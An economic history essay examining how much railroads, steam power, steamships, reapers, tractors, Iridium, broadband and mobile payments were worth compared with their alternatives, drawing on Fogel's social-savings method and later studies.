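Leunig offers the mail-order company Sears as an example of a business that canals could not have supported. By 1897 its catalogue ran to 786 pages and listed perhaps 40,000 products. Sears could buy in bulk and keep its prices down because railroads delivered quickly and reliably to customers all over the country.

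Fogel replied that economies of scale were too weak to produce a gain close to David's figure. If farmers had moved $214 million of resources from growing food to transporting it, agriculture would have shrunk by about 7%. Fogel and Stanley Engerman had estimated that on Southern slave plantations, 10% more inputs produced about 10.7% more output. Applied to all American farms, this effect would add only about $13 million to the loss, or 0.1% of GNP. If economies of scale were as strong as the growth economist Edward Denison thought they could be in the United States, they would add about $41 million.

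Fogel thought the best case for David's argument was Bessemer steel, a type made in large plants that might not have existed without the railroads' demand for rails. Without those plants, the steel industry would have used smaller and more expensive furnaces. Fogel put the extra cost at no more than $7 million a year, or 0.06% of GNP.

This is a good answer to the claim of a tenfold gain from economies of scale. It is less convincing as a limit on all indirect benefits, because it assumes the economy would have shrunk only by the amount needed to pay for transport. If firms and workers had left whole regions, the effect could have been much larger.

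### What railroads did for the value of land

Comparing towns with and without railroads cannot show how much growth the railroads created and how much they moved from other towns. *Tracks to Modernity* (2025), a paper on Danish railways, cites evidence that Swedish towns with early railways had lasting population growth, but some of those people might otherwise have lived in other towns.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in the published version of *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, approached the problem through what they call *market access*. A county has good market access if it can trade cheaply with many people. A new railroad can therefore improve the market access of counties hundreds of miles away. A simple version of the measure is:

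market access = sum over all other counties of (population × trade cost^−θ)

Here the trade cost is 1 plus the cost of shipping a ton divided by the average price of a ton of goods, and θ (theta) measures how strongly trade falls as costs rise. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, who later used the same method, estimated θ at about 3 and the average price at $38.70 a ton. With their numbers, a city of a million people at the end of the grain farmer's journey counts as a market of about 508,000 people by rail and 418,000 by the waterway, so losing the railroad shrinks that market by about 18%.

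Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated the cheapest routes between all pairs of counties, about five million in total, in 1870 and 1890. They compared the growth in each county's market access with the rise in the value of its farmland. They used land values because workers and money can move to wherever they earn most but land cannot, so the benefits of a better location should end up in the price of land.

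Companies may have built railroads where farming was about to boom anyway. A county's market access also changes when companies build railroads far away, so the working paper checked for this by using only those distant changes, and the results were similar.

"Railroads and American Economic Growth: A 'Market Access' Approach" (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) estimates that removing all railroads in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 60%. Since income from farmland was 5.35% of GNP, the annual loss would have been 3.2% of GNP, not far above Fogel's estimate of 2.7%, which he reached by a very different method.

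They disagree with Fogel much more about canals. In the published article, they find that new canals or better roads would have done little to reduce the loss, and in the working paper they estimated that Fogel's 5,000 miles of canals would have recovered only 13% of it. The canals would have brought many farms within 40 miles of water, but the railroad network was much denser and ran far closer than that to most farms. A farmer 35 miles from a canal would still have paid about $8 a ton to haul goods there by wagon. Even so, they found in the working paper that the canals' benefits would have exceeded their annual cost.

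### Canals and railroads as partners

Fogel took the map of hypothetical canals as given, and so did Donaldson and Hornbeck. Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, instead built a model in which transport companies choose which routes to build based on expected profit. The model covers the United States in 1861. With canals but no railroads, output in the model is 45% lower than it actually was, and with railroads but no canals it is 49% lower.

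Swisher concludes that canals and railroads were complements, each making the other more valuable. A railroad can cross hills where no canal could go, and each brings freight to the other. Companies build too few routes because they cannot charge for the extra trade that a new route creates elsewhere in the network. According to Swisher, removing either technology makes this underbuilding worse.

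Some of the model's results fit this conclusion better than others. Without canals, railroad companies build 45% fewer routes, as one would expect if the two are complements. But without railroads, canal companies build about six times as many routes and earn roughly eight times as much revenue. The added canals replace many of the missing railroads, but not enough to prevent a large loss.

The large loss also depends more on how Swisher calculates output than on the canals. When Swisher put a typical canal network from the model into Fogel's calculation, the loss was less than 10%. The 45% loss comes from a formula that links each city's output to the cost of trading with other cities, and the model treats growing transport networks as the only source of economic growth. Swisher therefore describes the estimates as an upper bound. They give a reason to consider how canals and railroads worked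 together, but they don't reliably measure what railroads were worth.

### When more production is worth more than it costs

Hornbeck and Rotemberg have made the most influential recent case that Fogel's method misses most of the gain. Their argument begins with firms that produce too little. Suppose a furniture workshop earns $1,000 for every $800 it spends on wood, wages and equipment. If it expanded on the same terms, society would gain another $200 for every extra $800 it spent. The workshop may stay small because no bank will lend to it, or because it would have to cut its prices to sell more.

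When a railroad arrives, people in distant towns can afford the workshop's furniture. The workshop buys more wood, hires more workers and creates another $200 of value for every $800 it spends, without having to get better at making furniture. Fogel's calculation includes the savings from cheaper freight but leaves out this $200, because Fogel assumed that extra inputs are worth exactly what they cost.

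The evidence comes from census records of manufacturing in about 1,800 counties between 1860 and 1880. Firms' spending on materials, labour and capital averaged about 80% of their revenue, as in the example. Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared counties whose market access grew by different amounts. Where it grew by 24% more, manufacturing revenue grew by about 19% more and spending on inputs by a similar percentage. Because revenue already exceeded spending, the surplus in dollars also grew, by about 20%.

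They found no clear improvement in how efficiently manufacturers turned inputs into goods. Counties mostly gained more workshops and factories of about the same size as before, so the argument differs from David's, which requires larger firms to have lower costs.

Some of the surplus may be a cost missing from the census. For example, the researchers estimated the annual cost of capital from mortgage interest rates, but a risky business needs to earn more than that. Capital was a small part of total spending, though. When the researchers assumed that firms used the right amount of capital, their main estimate of the national loss fell from 27% to 20%.

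### Why the social saving is not an upper bound

Fogel regarded the social saving as the most that railroads could have been worth, since people could adapt by shipping less. This is correct if every product is worth exactly what it costs to make. Suppose a flour mill ships 100 tons by railroad, and the next-best alternative costs $3 more per ton, so the social saving is $300. At the higher price, the mill's customers would buy only 50 tons. They would pay $150 more for those and lose the benefit of the other 50 tons, on which they had gained up to $3 a ton, or about $75 in total. The true loss is $225, less than the social saving.

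Now suppose customers pay $8 more per ton than the mill and the railroad spend to supply it. Giving up 50 tons then destroys another $400 of surplus, bringing the total loss to $625, more than twice the social saving. Adapting by shipping less increases the loss in this case because the mill was already producing too little. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) concludes that social savings are "not a meaningful upper bound".

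The extra $400 is a loss only if the mill's workers and grain go to uses worth no more than their cost. If another mill with the same $8 margin took them on, it would create the missing $400. The size of the national loss therefore depends on whether workers and materials would have moved to other American firms or never entered the American economy.

### How much depends on immigration

Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated the national loss under several assumptions about population. If the United States had had no railroads in 1890 but the same population, its *aggregate productivity*, which reflects the surplus of production over its costs, would have been 5.5% lower. The country would still have had most of its workers and materials, but more of them would have been in places where they created less surplus.

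The paper's total of 8.2% is the sum of 5.5% and Fogel's 2.7% for more expensive transport, and is three times Fogel's estimate. But the 2.7% covers only farm freight, while the 5.5% applies to the whole economy. With Fogel's 4.7% for all freight, the total would be about 10%, a little more than twice that 4.7%.

The much larger estimate of 27% assumes that, without railroads, enough people would have left the United States or never come to keep the buying power of wages there the same as it was with railroads. The population would then have been 66% lower. About four-fifths of the 27% comes from the smaller amount of labor and materials the country as a whole would have used.

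| Change in population | Change in workers' real wages | Change in aggregate productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | −33% | −5.5% |
| −33% | −22% | −14% |
| −51% | −13% | −20% |
| −66% | None | −27% |

A 66% fall in population seems too large, since it would have left the country with only about a quarter more people than it had in 1840. Immigrants and their American-born children made up about a third of the 1890 population, so even without any of them, the fall would have been only half as large. That is the case in which productivity falls by 14%. The 51% case is based on how readily Americans moved between counties, but moving to another continent was harder. Railroads may also have affected how many children people had or how many survived, but the figures do not show that this would account for the rest.

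The largest productivity loss in the table occurs in the case where workers lose nothing. Suppose the country has 100 identical workshops, and without railroads it has 34. The total surplus falls by 66%, but each remaining worker produces and earns as much as before. The 27% is therefore a loss to the American economy as a whole, not a 27% fall in income per person. Some of it might not be a loss to the world, because the missing immigrants would have worked somewhere else, and if European firms also produced too little, their work there would have created a surplus too.

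Without railroads, workers would have lost most if the population had stayed the same. They would have crowded into the areas near waterways. With less land per worker and more expensive goods, their real wages would have fallen by a third. The 5.5% estimate leaves out most of this loss because it measures only the change in surplus. The fall in wages is far larger than Fogel's estimate would suggest, but it comes from a model rather than wage records, so it depends on the model's assumptions about trade and land.

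Another assumption matters almost as much as the one about population. The researchers had detailed cost records only for manufacturing, and they assumed that farms and other businesses in the same county underproduced as much as manufacturers did. If only manufacturers underproduced, the estimated gain falls from 27% of GDP to 16.5%. Combining this with the smaller fall in population would presumably bring the estimate well below 14%. The result could still be larger than Fogel's, and the basic argument does not depend on the exact number. But the evidence for a gain of more than a quarter of GDP is much weaker than the evidence that Fogel left something out.

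### What canals could have replaced

Fogel's 5,000 miles of extra canals make little difference in this model, reducing the productivity loss from 27% to 24%, or by about an eighth. If railroads had existed but charged twice as much, the loss would have been about 9%. Expensive railroads would have been a much better substitute for cheap ones than the new canals, because they would still have spared farmers the long wagon trips.

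Better roads would have helped with those trips. Donaldson and Hornbeck found in a working paper that cheaper wagon transport could have recovered about 20% of the loss in land value. Most of that benefit would have been available even with railroads, so the railroads probably did little to discourage road improvements.

These comparisons use canals and wagons much as they were in 1890. The studies do not estimate what inventors would have done in several decades without railroads. They might have built faster boats or developed motor trucks sooner, in which case the railroads were worth less than these figures suggest.

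## How long water power, sailing ships and horses stayed competitive

New technologies usually spread slowly. Arnulf Grübler's study of 265 innovations, cited in Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, found that most took 15 to 30 years to grow from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Economists have blamed such delays on lack of information, poor access to credit or resistance from people who stood to lose. A simpler possibility is that the old technology was still cheaper for many of its users.

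Suppose the new parcel carriers had started by charging $12 when the old ones charged $10. Most customers would have been right to stay with the old ones. If the new price then fell by 50 cents a year, the two would be equal after four years. If the old carriers also improved and cut their price by 25 cents a year, it would take eight. Customers on remote routes, where the old service cost $15, would switch on the first day. The new method would therefore spread over many years even though everyone always picked the cheaper service.

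### Steam engines and water wheels

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam had little effect on the British economy for decades. Leunig reports that the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated all the steam engines in Britain in 1800 were worth about 0.2% of GDP. Watt's improvements to earlier engines accounted for about half of that. The historian Dan Bogart valued turnpike trusts, which improved roads and charged tolls, at 1.65% of national income or more in 1815. Leunig considers it an open question whether toll roads mattered so much more than steam, since the estimates come from different researchers and years. But 0.2% is plausible for 1800, because Britain had few steam engines and many water wheels.

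*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives figures for both kinds of power and for the annual cost of a horsepower of steam.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

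The costs are for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal, such as Manchester, except for the 1760 figure, which is for an engine in a mine. Costs fell partly because engines burned less coal. Before Watt, an engine needed about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century about 5, and those of the early 20th century about 2.

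High-pressure steam engines saved coal, so they were adopted earlier where coal was expensive. Tin mines in Cornwall, far from the coalfields, used them early in the 19th century. Textile mills had cheaper coal, and the engines did not pay there until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s.

Water power was also improving. The economic historian Jeremy Atack calculated that the costs of both steam and water power in the United States fell rapidly during the century. The cost of steam fell faster, but steam did not become the cheaper choice for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s.

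The other limit on water power was the number of good sites. By 1907 British steam engines supplied about 54 times as much power as water did, and rivers could not have replaced them all. Leunig points out that the other alternatives, wind and animals, cost considerably more than water. The value of steam could therefore grow much faster than its price fell.

Suppose a district can get 100 horsepower from good river sites at £10 per horsepower a year, another 100 from poorer sites at £15, and any more from horses at £25. If it needs 300 horsepower and steam costs £20, steam replaces only the horses and saves £500 a year. If steam falls to £8, it replaces everything and saves £2,600. If demand then grows to 1,000 horsepower, the saving rises to £14,500, because horses would have had to supply all the extra power. The price of steam has fallen by 60%, but its social saving is 29 times as large.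 This exaggerates the district's gain, since it would never have used so much power at £25.

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain.

| Period | Stationary engines | All steam, including railways |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points a year | 0.01 points a year |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
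| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed most in 1850–70, roughly a century after Watt's patent, and about two-thirds of that contribution came from railways. Stationary engines had their largest effect even later.

Like other growth accounting estimates, these figures do not measure how much slower Britain would have grown without steam. Crafts also gives social savings for stationary steam engines, reaching 1.8% of GDP in 1910, but these compare new engines with older ones. The 1.8% is the extra cost of getting 1910's power from engines as expensive to run as those of 1870. Without any steam, many factories would have had to shut down or use a power source worse than an 1870 engine.

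Steam may also have helped the economy in ways that neither method measures. Before 1850 these effects were probably small, because inventors had developed the major textile machines for other kinds of power. Larger effects are more likely from later engines such as the Corliss, which arrived in Britain in 1861. It supplied power more smoothly and may have made it easier for manufacturers to build large factories and cluster in cities. If so, counting this effect would strengthen the conclusion that steam mattered most after 1850.

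### Coal took up cargo space

Sailing ships were harder to replace because wind was free. Steamship owners had to buy coal, and carrying it left less room for cargo. Kaukiainen (2004) explains in *Coal and Canvas* that steamships were therefore competitive at first only on fairly short routes with high and steady demand.

Suppose a steamship can carry 1,000 tons, travels 200 miles a day and burns 10 tons of coal a day. A better engine would burn 5 tons a day.

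| Length of voyage | Coal on board | Room for cargo | Room for cargo with the better engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 50 tons | 950 tons | 975 tons |
| 5,000 miles | 250 tons | 750 tons | 875 tons |
| 10,000 miles | 500 tons | 500 tons | 750 tons |

The better engine lets a ship carry less than 3% more cargo on the shortest voyage but 50% more on the longest. A port selling coal halfway along the 10,000-mile route would help the old ship just as much, because the ship could set out with half the coal.

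Distance was less of a disadvantage for real steamships than this, at least once engines had improved. Kaukiainen cites the economic historian Knick Harley's estimates of what steamships spent in the early 1870s to move 1,000 tons of cargo 1,000 miles. The cost was £100 if the whole voyage was 1,000 miles long, £111 if it was 5,000 and £114 if it was 10,000. A 14% difference could still decide whether a merchant hired a steamship or a sailing ship if the two cost about the same. In 1865, the longest route on which steam could compete for bulk cargo was about 3,000 miles, in the Mediterranean fruit trade.

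The average British steamship used less than half as much coal per horsepower in 1870 as in 1855, according to *The Wind of Change* (Pascali, 2014), and more ports had begun to stock coal. Sailing ships fell from over two-thirds of the tonnage built in the 1860s to 15% in the early 1870s. By the end of the 1880s they survived mainly on voyages around the world, to Australia and to the west coast of the Americas. By 1910 they had almost disappeared from international trade.

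Historians date the end of sail differently, partly because they measure different things. Pascali reports that in 1869 more British steam tonnage than sailing tonnage left English ports for foreign trade. The economist Tim Hatton, writing about voyages to Australia, cites an earlier historian's view that 1850–75 were the sailing ship's greatest years and that steam did not finally eclipse it until the 1880s. Both can be true because port records count a ship every time it leaves, so a steamer that makes ten short trips a year appears ten times as often as a sailing ship that makes one voyage to Sydney.

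Steam's advantage over sail also depended on a route's winds. Winds in the North Atlantic blow clockwise, so a fast sailing ship took about as long for a round trip from Lisbon to Cape Verde as for one from Lisbon to Salvador in Brazil. A steamer needed only half as long for the Cape Verde trip as for the Brazilian one. *From Sail to Steam* (2025) finds that steam cut travel times on recorded voyages to Barcelona by 61–70%, and by more in winter. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, gave steamers a further advantage because sailing ships could not sail through it.

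Steam probably increased trade much more than one would estimate from cost figures alone. Pascali estimates that faster voyages account for about half of the growth in international trade in the second half of the 19th century. The calculation compares steamers with a clipper, one of the fastest types of sailing ship, but does not allow for how much sailing ships might have improved if steam had never replaced them.

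### Did steam make sailing ships better?

Many writers on innovation believe that competition from steam led shipbuilders to improve sailing ships. They call this the *sailing ship effect*, and apply the name to any old technology that improves when a new one threatens it. If the effect was real, the sailing ships of 1880 were better than they would have been without steam, so comparing steamers with them would understate steam's value. The usual error is to overstate a new technology's value by comparing it with a neglected old one.

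The evidence is weak for the well-known idea that competition from steamships spurred improvements in sailing ships. *The “sailing ship effect”* (Mendonça, 2013) found that merchant sailing ships were modernised before steamships were effective competitors, which is too early for steam to have caused it. But *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023) analysed new statistics and concluded that the effect did occur.

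Mendonça later found some evidence of a link too. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, studied the average size of British sailing ships and steamships each year from 1865 to 1914. They first used a standard test, which assumes that a change in one type leads to a proportional change in the other, and found no link in either direction. They then sorted each year's growth into five categories, from very slow to very fast, and tested whether growth in one type helped predict the other's category the next year. By this test, changes in sailing ship size followed changes in steamship size, but the reverse effect was not statistically significant.

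This result gives little support to the idea that competition from steam pushed shipbuilders to improve sail. The estimated effect of sail on steam was larger than that of steam on sail, but too imprecise to be statistically significant, so it is hard to tell which type was leading. Average size is also an ambiguous sign of progress. As steamers took over the short routes, owners may have scrapped their smaller sailing ships, which would have raised the average size of the rest even if nobody had built a better one. New hull materials and building methods also made both types larger. Mendonça's argument from timing seems more persuasive, although builders could have begun to respond before steamers were competitive on the routes their sailing ships served.

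### How large a farm needed a reaper

Two farmers with the same soil and the same wages may make different choices because one has more land. Paul David, the economic historian who criticised Fogel for leaving out the gains from larger factories, used this in 1966 to explain why farmers in the American Midwest bought few mechanical reapers until the 1850s. A reaper was a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. It cost the same whether it cut 10 acres or 100, so it paid only on farms above a certain size:

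break-even acreage = annual fixed cost of the machine ÷ saving per acre

David measured costs and savings in days of a farm labourer's pay. Around 1850 a reaper cost about 98 days' pay. If it lasted ten years and the interest rate was 6%, owning it cost about 13% of its price each year, or 12.7 days' pay. It saved 0.273 days of labour per acre, so it broke even at 46.5 acres of grain (12.7 ÷ 0.273), more than most farms in the region grew.

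By the mid-1850s, wages had risen relative to the price of a reaper, which now cost about 74 days' pay. The annual cost was therefore 9.6 days' pay, and the break-even size fell to 35 acres. Farms were also planting more grain, so many more of them reached that size.

A farmer just above the break-even size gained very little from a reaper. In 1850, a farmer with 47 acres would have saved 12.8 days' pay by using one, at a cost of 12.7. A farmer with 100 acres would have saved 27.3, for a net gain of 14.6 days' pay.

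The economic historian Alan Olmstead replied in 1975 that farmers did not have to buy a reaper alone. Neighbours bought machines together, and some owners cut other people's grain for a fee. Two 25-acre farms together had enough land to justify one. Sharing had limits, because neighbours' grain ripened at about the same time and one machine could cut only so much before the rest spoiled. But if size had been the only obstacle, many small farms could have used a reaper years earlier. Olmstead thought improvements in the machines were an important part of the explanation for the delay.

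The break-even size also depends on how long a reaper lasted. If it wore out in five years instead of ten, owning it would cost 23% of its price each year, and the break-even size in 1850 would be about 82 acres. A more durable reaper could therefore spread to much smaller farms at the same price.

### Horses and tractors

Historians have used the same kind of calculation for tractors, and many concluded that farmers were too slow to buy them. Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not. American farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors had been on sale for decades by 1940, but they spread fastest after that.

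The price of tractors does not explain this timing. Adjusted for inflation, tractors cost about as much in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. One estimate that also adjusts for quality shows prices falling steeply until the mid-1920s and changing little afterwards.

Manuelli and Seshadri argue that the explanation leaves out the cost of using horses, which needed more labour than tractors. Suppose that ploughing a field with horses takes two days of work and $2 for the horses, while a tractor takes half a day and $5 for the machine and fuel. At a wage of $1.50 a day, horses cost $5 and the tractor $5.75. At $3 a day, horses cost $8 and the tractor $6.50. The farmer should switch when the wage passes $2 a day, even if neither the tractor nor the horses have changed.

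Real farm wages stagnated from 1910 until about 1930, then fell by half in four years, which made horses more attractive again. Wages doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors also became much better. Manuelli and Seshadri built a quality index from the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955, and it more than doubled from 1920 to 1955.

They put these changes into a model in which farmers can rent any machine, animal or piece of land, and always choose the cheapest combination. Renting removes the problem of farm size, because nobody has to buy a whole tractor. The model leaves out credit problems, ignorance and resistance to change, yet the number of tractors it predicts closely follows the actual number from 1910 to 1960.

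The researchers then changed one thing at a time. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model has about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and with tractor quality fixed at its 1910 level, it has far too few, especially after 1940. Fixing the price of horses makes hardly any difference, because the animals themselves were a small part of the cost of farming with them. Treating a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one makes farmers seem to have adopted tractors too slowly, as earlier researchers had thought.

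Expected improvements gave farmers another reason to wait. A tractor loses some of its value when a better one comes out. The model includes this loss in the cost of using a tractor, so rapid progress can slow adoption for a while.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960. The real test is how well the model matches tractor use between those years and outcomes it was not built to explain. It does fairly well on these, reproducing the large fall in farm employment in the 1940s and 1950s and much of the movement in land prices. But the number of horses in the model falls too quickly after 1940.

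Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that adoption can be slow without any barriers, though some barriers surely existed, since some farmers could not borrow or rent when they wanted to. The model also takes the quality of tractors in each year as given, so it does not explain why manufacturers took so long to build good ones. If more research could have produced the tractors of 1950 in 1930, farmers who kept their horses chose sensibly given the machines on sale, but the country still lost from the delay.

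## Satellite phones, broadband and mobile payments

Tractors took decades to become clearly better than horses, whereas Iridium, a satellite network for mobile phones, started with a lead and lost it. When engineers designed it in the late 1980s, no other mobile phone service worked almost everywhere on Earth. By the time it opened in 1998, cheaper phones worked in many of the places where its intended customers went.

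### A rival that grew while the satellites went up

According to company legend, the idea for the Iridium satellite phone network came in 1987, when Karen Bertiger, an estate agent, complained about having to close a deal from an island in the Bahamas without a phone. Her husband, Bary, was an engineer at Motorola. Mobile phones then worked only near a radio tower, and few places outside big cities had towers. *The Rise and Fall of Iridium*, a Harvard Business School case (MacCormack and Herman, 2000), recounts how Bertiger and two colleagues proposed using satellites instead. A call would go up to a satellite about 450 miles overhead, pass from one satellite to the next, and come down near the person being called. Covering the whole planet took 66 satellites.

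Motorola announced the Iridium project in June 1990, expecting to spend $3.5 billion and finish by 1996. The first satellites were launched in May 1997, and service began on 1 November 1998. Iridium filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, after an investment of about $5 billion, according to NYU Stern's *Iridium* (2002). A new owner bought the operating assets in 2000 for $25 million.

| Date | Iridium subscribers |
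|---|---|
| Company forecast from about 1991, for its first year | 1.4 million |
| Company forecast when service began, for the end of 1999 | 600,000 |
| Actual, end of 1998 | 3,000 |
| Actual, March 1999 | Just over 10,000 |
| Actual, summer 1999 | 55,000 |

Forecasts for cellular service, the ground-based alternative, rose sharply between 1985 and 1995. In 1985 the world had about 250,000 cellular subscribers, and AT&T was forecasting up to 30 million in the United States by 2000. By 1995, some analysts expected more than 100 million in the United States by 2000. Iridium had by then raised $1.6 billion and almost finished its design. A cellular company could put up towers in one city and start charging customers before moving on to the next, while Iridium needed nearly all its satellites in orbit before it could sell a reliable call.

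In 1997 the company redesigned its phones to use cellular networks where they existed and satellites elsewhere. Its chief executive, Edward Staiano, admitted that it had "underestimated the growth of cellular". The redesign made the phone more useful, but customers would now use the satellites only where there was no tower.

This made each satellite call very expensive, and the handset cost another $3,000. NYU Stern puts the price for an American customer at $70 a month plus $4–8 a minute. Motorola had forecast $50 a month and $3 a minute. MacCormack and Herman give about $3 a minute, or $7–8 for international calls. Local companies resold the service at different prices, which may explain the discrepancy.

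Suppose a traveller makes 200 minutes of calls a month and has a satellite handset that lasts three years. The handset and monthly fee together cost about $153 a month. If cellular networks cover a fifth of the calls, this fixed cost comes to about $1 for each of the other 160 minutes. If they cover nine-tenths, it comes to nearly $8 for each of the remaining 20. Call charges are extra in both cases. Far fewer people would pay for the same satellite service in the second case.

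Iridium also made mistakes that had little to do with cellular phones. Handsets arrived late, the software had faults, and the company allowed only five weeks for customer trials. Early users complained of interference and dropped calls. Advertising brought in over 850,000 enquiries, but hardly any of the people who enquired had signed up by the end of the year. The company had little time to fix these problems because it was heavily in debt, and revenue from its 55,000 customers could not cover even the interest.

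Some of the other failings mattered mainly because customers had an alternative. The phone was the size of a brick and needed a clear view of the sky, so it did not work indoors. Someone with no other way to call might have put up with these limits, but a business traveller in a city could use a small cellular phone indoors.

Better marketing would probably not have saved Iridium either. In 1999 it turned to industries such as mining, shipping and oil exploration, where its advantage was greatest. The consulting firm Booz-Allen projected more than 270,000 customers in these industries, less than half the 600,000 that Iridium needed to break even. Globalstar, a competitor with fewer satellites, went bankrupt too, in 2002. A better launch might have delayed Iridium's bankruptcy, but the growth of cellular seems to have been the main reason the market was too small for a $5 billion system.

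The $25 million sale price reflects what a buyer expected to earn from the network, which is much less than the network was worth to some users. In March 2000, two Norwegians skiing to the North Pole heard that Iridium was about to switch off their phone. No other satellite phone worked in the Arctic, so without it they would have had no contact with anyone. The new owner kept the satellites in use.

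Satellite service has since come to ordinary phones. iPhones have been able to send emergency messages by satellite since November 2022, and T-Mobile began selling a texting service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites in July 2025. Customers no longer need a $3,000 handset, so the service can be worthwhile even for people who are out of range of a tower for only a few days a year. It still adds very little in a city, but at sea or in the mountains its only close substitutes are other satellite services.

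### What dial-up would have earned

Unlike Iridium, broadband succeeded, but its sales figures are a poor measure of what it added. In September 2001, about 45 million American households reached the internet by dial-up, a slow connection over an ordinary phone line, and 10 million had broadband. By March 2006, 34 million had dial-up and 47 million had broadband. Households paid $20–22 billion for broadband that year. In *The Broadband Bonus*, Greenstein and McDevitt (2009) followed Fogel's approach to railroads and asked how much of this money dial-up would have earned anyway.

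They assumed that dial-up cost $20 a month and broadband $36 or $40. Many dial-up users also paid about $20 a month for a second phone line, so that they could make calls while online. With broadband at $40, the new revenue depends on what a household was paying for before:

| Household | Pays for broadband | Stops paying for | New revenue a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the internet | $40 | Nothing | $40 |
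| Switches from dial-up | $40 | Dial-up, $20 | $20 |
| Switches and drops its second phone line | $40 | Dial-up and line, $40 | $0 |

In 2003, about 5.5 million more households got broadband, which brought in $2.6 billion a year at $40 a month. Greenstein and McDevitt assumed that 81% of them had switched from dial-up and that a third of those dropped a second phone line. Subtracting the $1.1 billion in lost dial-up fees and nearly $0.4 billion in lost phone charges leaves only $1.2 billion in new revenue.

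They repeated the calculation for each year from 1999 to 2006. Of the $20–22 billion that households spent on broadband in 2006, they estimated that $8.3–10.6 billion was new spending and the rest, more than half, had moved from dial-up and second phone lines. The result depends on how many households switched, which no survey recorded every year. If every broadband household had switched from dial-up, the higher estimate would fall to $8.3 billion.

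Customers also gained $4.8–6.7 billion in consumer surplus. Some of the new revenue paid for cables, equipment and maintenance, so not all of it was a gain to society. Upgrading the lines cost about $400–500 per household in most cities in the early 2000s. The researchers used revenue because they lacked good data on what the service cost to provide. The total of revenue and consumer surplus, $13–17 billion, therefore probably overstates what these households and their suppliers gained.

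Even this total is only about a tenth of the $134 billion that Connected Nation, a group that promotes broadband, had claimed in 2008 for rural areas alone. Other estimates were $300 billion and, from the economists Robert Crandall and Charles Jackson, $500 billion. Crandall and Jackson counted broadband's full value to its users without subtracting what they would have got from dial-up. Many estimates also included large indirect benefits, or were based on far more households having broadband than the 47 million, out of 112 million, that had it in 2006.

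The official price index for internet access had a different flaw. Dial-up and broadband prices changed little from 1997 to 2005, so the index hardly moved even though millions of households were switching to broadband, a better service. It then fell by 18% in 2006. Greenstein and McDevitt think it fell mainly because AOL, the largest dial-up company, stopped charging for access after losing customers to broadband, though they could not check this against the confidential data behind the index. If they are right, the index recorded the benefit of broadband several years late, and as a fall in the price of dial-up.

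Their own method leaves out benefits to anyone other than households and their internet suppliers. For example, when people spent longer online, Google sold more advertising and Amazon sold more goods. The method also leaves out services that companies might never have created for dial-up. An hour of video made for a slow broadband connection of 750 kilobits a second would take over 13 hours to download at dial-up's top speed of 56 kilobits a second.

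This is a version of Paul David's objection to Fogel, that a new technology changes what the rest of the economy produces. Greenstein and McDevitt accept that the objection becomes more serious with time, but argue that it mattered little in the eight years they studied, because surveys found that people did much the same things online after upgrading. That defence is reasonable for 2006 but would not work for a study of broadband today, when so many businesses depend on fast connections.

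Comparing today's broadband with 2006 dial-up would also overstate the gain, because a 56-kilobit modem was not the only alternative. Phone companies already had a system called ISDN that could carry 128 kilobits a second over telephone lines, and they might have improved it if cable and faster telephone connections had not arrived. Even so, the gain from broadband today is probably much larger than the 2006 estimate.

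### Why card users kept their cards

Dial-up did little to slow the move to broadband, because the difference was obvious. Payment cards did much more to slow the adoption of phone payments. M-Pesa, which Safaricom and Vodafone launched in Kenya in 2007, lets people pay by text message without a bank account. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shop or petrol station, which credits it to an account linked to the customer's phone. The customer can then send the money to someone else, who can withdraw it as cash from another agent.

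Han and Wang (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Leapfrogging*, argue that rich countries adopted mobile payments slowly because so many of their people already had good payment cards. In the United States, only about a quarter of adults paid by phone in 2017, mostly with services such as Apple Pay that work through an existing bank card. In China, people made 276.8 billion mobile payments that year, about 200 per person. In Kenya, nearly 70% of adults were using mobile payments within four years of their launch.

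The model compares the cost of each way to pay, including handling, fraud and other costs to society. Someone who spends $10,000 a year creates costs of $230 with cash, $140 with a debit card and $139.50 with a phone. Switching to a phone therefore saves $90.50 a year if the person used cash, but only 50 cents if they used a debit card.

Each new method also has a one-off cost, such as opening an account and learning to use it. In the model, the yearly cost of this is 5% of the one-off cost, so people switch once their income is high enough for the savings to cover it:

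income needed to switch = 5% of the one-off cost ÷ saving per dollar spent

| Switch | One-off cost | Saving per $1,000 spent | Yearly income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to card | $590 | $9.00 | About $3,300 |
| Cash to a service like M-Pesa | $176 | $9.05 | About $970 |
| Card to an add-on like Apple Pay | $78 | $0.05 | About $78,000 |

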